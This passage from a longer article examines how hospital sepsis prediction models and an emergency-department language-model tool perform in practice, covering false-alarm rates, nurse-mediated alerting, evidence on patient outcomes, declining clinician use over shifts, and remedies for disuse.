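The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table shows the new version's results with its threshold set in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

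| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, is close to the 2% example. Even with 96% specificity, four out of five patients flagged there did not develop sepsis. Michigan had more than twice as much sepsis but did worse because its specificity was lower. The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more false alarms or missed cases than it expected.

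Some sepsis alerts can't come in time. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on the score in a patient's first hour if a basic blood count isn't back yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases had already met the criteria for sepsis by then, and the study left them out. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system.

### A new score every fifteen minutes

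Both Epic models recalculate a patient's score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for days can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters at three hospitals around Boston, where the newer model was producing scores that clinicians didn't see.

The researchers found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once. That rose to 24 when they judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by stay leaves out much of the burden on staff, because ten false alarms about one patient count as one even though staff have to deal with all ten.

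If one alert in 25 is right and a nurse spends four minutes on each, finding one case of sepsis takes 100 minutes. Many nurses would think catching sepsis early was worth that time, if they had it. By the threshold formula, checking every alert is worthwhile if missing the case is at least 24 times as bad as making a needless check.

Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, and they recommend some form of muting. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alarm earlier in their stay. If a patient sets one off at 8 a.m. and starts to deteriorate at 1 p.m., the staff can't get another alert until 4 p.m.

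The Boston hospitals used a version that Epic had not adjusted to their patients, so a tuned version may perform better. A hospital could also have a sharp rise in the score trigger an alert, though neither study tested that.

### Nurses between the alert and the doctor

Staff at Duke University Hospital had learnt to dismiss an older sepsis alert that popped up on screens. In 2016 the hospital began work on a replacement, Sepsis Watch, which sends alerts to a small team of rapid response nurses. They watch a list of patients on a tablet and phone the emergency doctor about anyone at high risk. The number of patients is small enough for a dedicated team to handle. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk.

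Duke also benefited from a high rate of sepsis because, other things being equal, a smaller share of alerts are false when a condition is more common. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis by the hospital's own definition. That is close to the bottom row of the false-alarm table, but the rate must be lower among all the department's patients, since many go home.

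A WIRED article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, describes doctors who reacted to the phone calls with indifference or suspicion and wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses who led the team. Many of the doctors were also not used to taking direction from nurses.

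The nurses worked out their own solutions. Before phoning a doctor, they checked the alert against the patient's chart so that they could give medical reasons for it, and they avoided calling at certain times of day. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher whom Duke invited to observe them, calls this "repair work". This work takes skilled nursing time, which a hospital that budgets only for the software will not have allowed for.

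Elish also found that staff had invented explanations for how the system worked. One nurse thought it searched the record for keywords, which it doesn't. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians, which invites automation bias. Duke changed its training and documentation because of the nurses' feedback.

Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, sent alerts from another sepsis model, COMPOSER, to nurses because the alerts appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart. Nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not look at a particular chart for some time. The nurses passed on about 55% of alerts, sparing doctors the rest. The developers reported in *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*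 (2026) that adding a language model made the tool more acceptable to clinicians without delaying antibiotics.

By contrast, the RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey no longer rely on someone to decide whether to call for help. When a patient's score on another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, triggers an alert, the system automatically notifies the rapid response team. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that mortality was 18% lower under this system. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, notes that the team was also called out more often. Because no nurse filters the alerts, each false alarm takes up the whole team's time.

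### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Clinicians responded far more readily to TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, than to Epic's first model. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient visits to five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, which is fewer than two false alarms for each true one. At one hospital, the developers followed clinicians' advice and made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting. That should reduce false alarms, but it also delays some alerts.

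The main study of patients' outcomes covered more than 590,000 visits. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. All the patients compared had set off an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Doctors may respond fastest when the diagnosis is straightforward or the ward is quiet, and patients might do better in those circumstances anyway.

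The evidence for COMPOSER comes from a before-and-after study of 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. Physician's Weekly reports that the death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%. Studies like this can mislead if the alert changes who gets the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital used to diagnose sepsis in 100 patients a year, 11 of whom died. With an alert, its staff look harder and also diagnose 20 patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies, as they would have without the alert. The death rate falls from 11% to 10%, but no one has been saved.

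The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says Duke has doubled the share of sepsis patients who get a required set of early tests and treatments within three hours. The figure measures care rather than survival, and there is no comparison group.

Randomised evidence is scarcer. In a trial at one centre in Thailand, 68% of patients in the group with a machine-learning alert got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. Only three of the 11 studies in that review looked at what happened once an alert was in use.

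*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts, simple and complex, and found a 19% lower risk of death. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that deaths among flagged patients fell by 14% after the NHS introduced an alert in north-west London. Well-delivered alerts seem likely to save some lives, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. If so, some patients probably die because staff ignore a well-delivered alert without looking at the patient.

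### Fewer clicks as the shift goes on

An alert interrupts people who may not want it. A tool that doctors open themselves avoids this, but they have to remember it and find time to use it. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) describes a four-week trial of such a tool, published in *Nature Medicine*. SHAKED uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, and only one unit had the tool.

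Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs from the tool clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue for the fall from 68% to 30%. Fatigue could explain a decline within a shift, but doctors start each shift rested, so it doesn't easily explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learnt which cases the tool helped with. Their odds of using it were about three times as high when a radiology consultation was involved, which suggests they were choosing when to use it. Hours on shift may also reflect something other than fatigue, such as the department filling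 up during the day.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. In *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026), the developers at Rambam hospital in Haifa had claimed that what appears to be the same system cut an hour from the time needed to admit patients and 25 minutes from the wait for a consultation. By the end of the trial, doctors mostly weren't opening the tool, so the trial can't show how much time it would save if they did. The trial also found no harm to patients from doctors leaving the tool closed.

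### Five remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested the usual remedies for disuse in very different settings, and in hospitals they have nearly always tested several at once.

| Remedy | Where tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Letting users adjust the output | Laboratory | More people chose the model |
| Feedback on outcomes | British hospitals, with forms and a computer | More first diagnoses were correct |
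| Local leadership and training | Hospitals and clinics, within wider programmes | Use was higher |
| Silent trial before launch | Hospitals | Showed how many false alarms to expect |
| Asking for a reason for each override | Cook County, within a wider programme | Doctors used the rule for 83% of patients |

The case for adjustable output rests on experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose participants were not treating patients. Small adjustments might also be useless in triage. If a nurse could move an 18% risk by at most five points, the patient would still be above a 10% threshold whatever the nurse knew. A tight limit protects the model's accuracy from needless changes, but the woman on dialysis in Nevada needed someone who could reject the advice completely. TriageGO lets nurses choose any level, but its evaluation did not compare this with a more restrictive version.

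Feedback is better supported by evidence from patients. In the 1986 study of the abdominal pain program, doctors who also received reports on their own accuracy did somewhat better than those who had only the form and the computer. But watching a model make mistakes can cause algorithm aversion, so a hospital that reviews only the model's failures could drive clinicians away from a good tool. It would be fairer to report the clinician's record alongside the model's for the same patients.

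The effect of local leadership is the hardest to test, because a hospital can't randomly decide which staff will be enthusiastic. Airedale, which had a committed surgeon, kept the abdominal pain program for 12 years, while most of the north-western districts dropped it within a year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a language-model tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. The researchers concluded that a good model was not enough without a close fit to clinicians' work and an active effort to win their support. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, which makes it easier to tell whether the whole programme worked than how much each part contributed.

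Use of a new record-search tool at Duke rose when it launched across the health system with required training. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people trying the tool each day went from 2.9 to 61.0. The launch also opened the tool to many more staff, so training can't explain the whole increase. Clinicians may also accept a search tool more readily than one that disagrees with them.

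A hospital loses less from a silent trial than from a failed launch. The Boston hospitals could learn that they faced 24 false alerts for every true one before any nurse received an alert. They could then have changed the threshold, tuned the model or decided against it. A silent trial also measures accuracy more cleanly, because the alerts can't yet influence whom doctors test and treat. It can't show whether staff will respond to the alerts, or whether patients will do better if staff respond.

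Asking doctors for a reason when they reject a model's advice gives the hospital something to check and makes them pause before dismissing good advice. At Cook County, this requirement was part of a programme that also included months of training, so its separate effect is unknown. In the Dutch HEART trial, doctors didn't always give a reason. The requirement could also lead a tired doctor to accept advice that looks wrong late in a shift, if disagreeing takes a typed sentence and agreeing takes one click.
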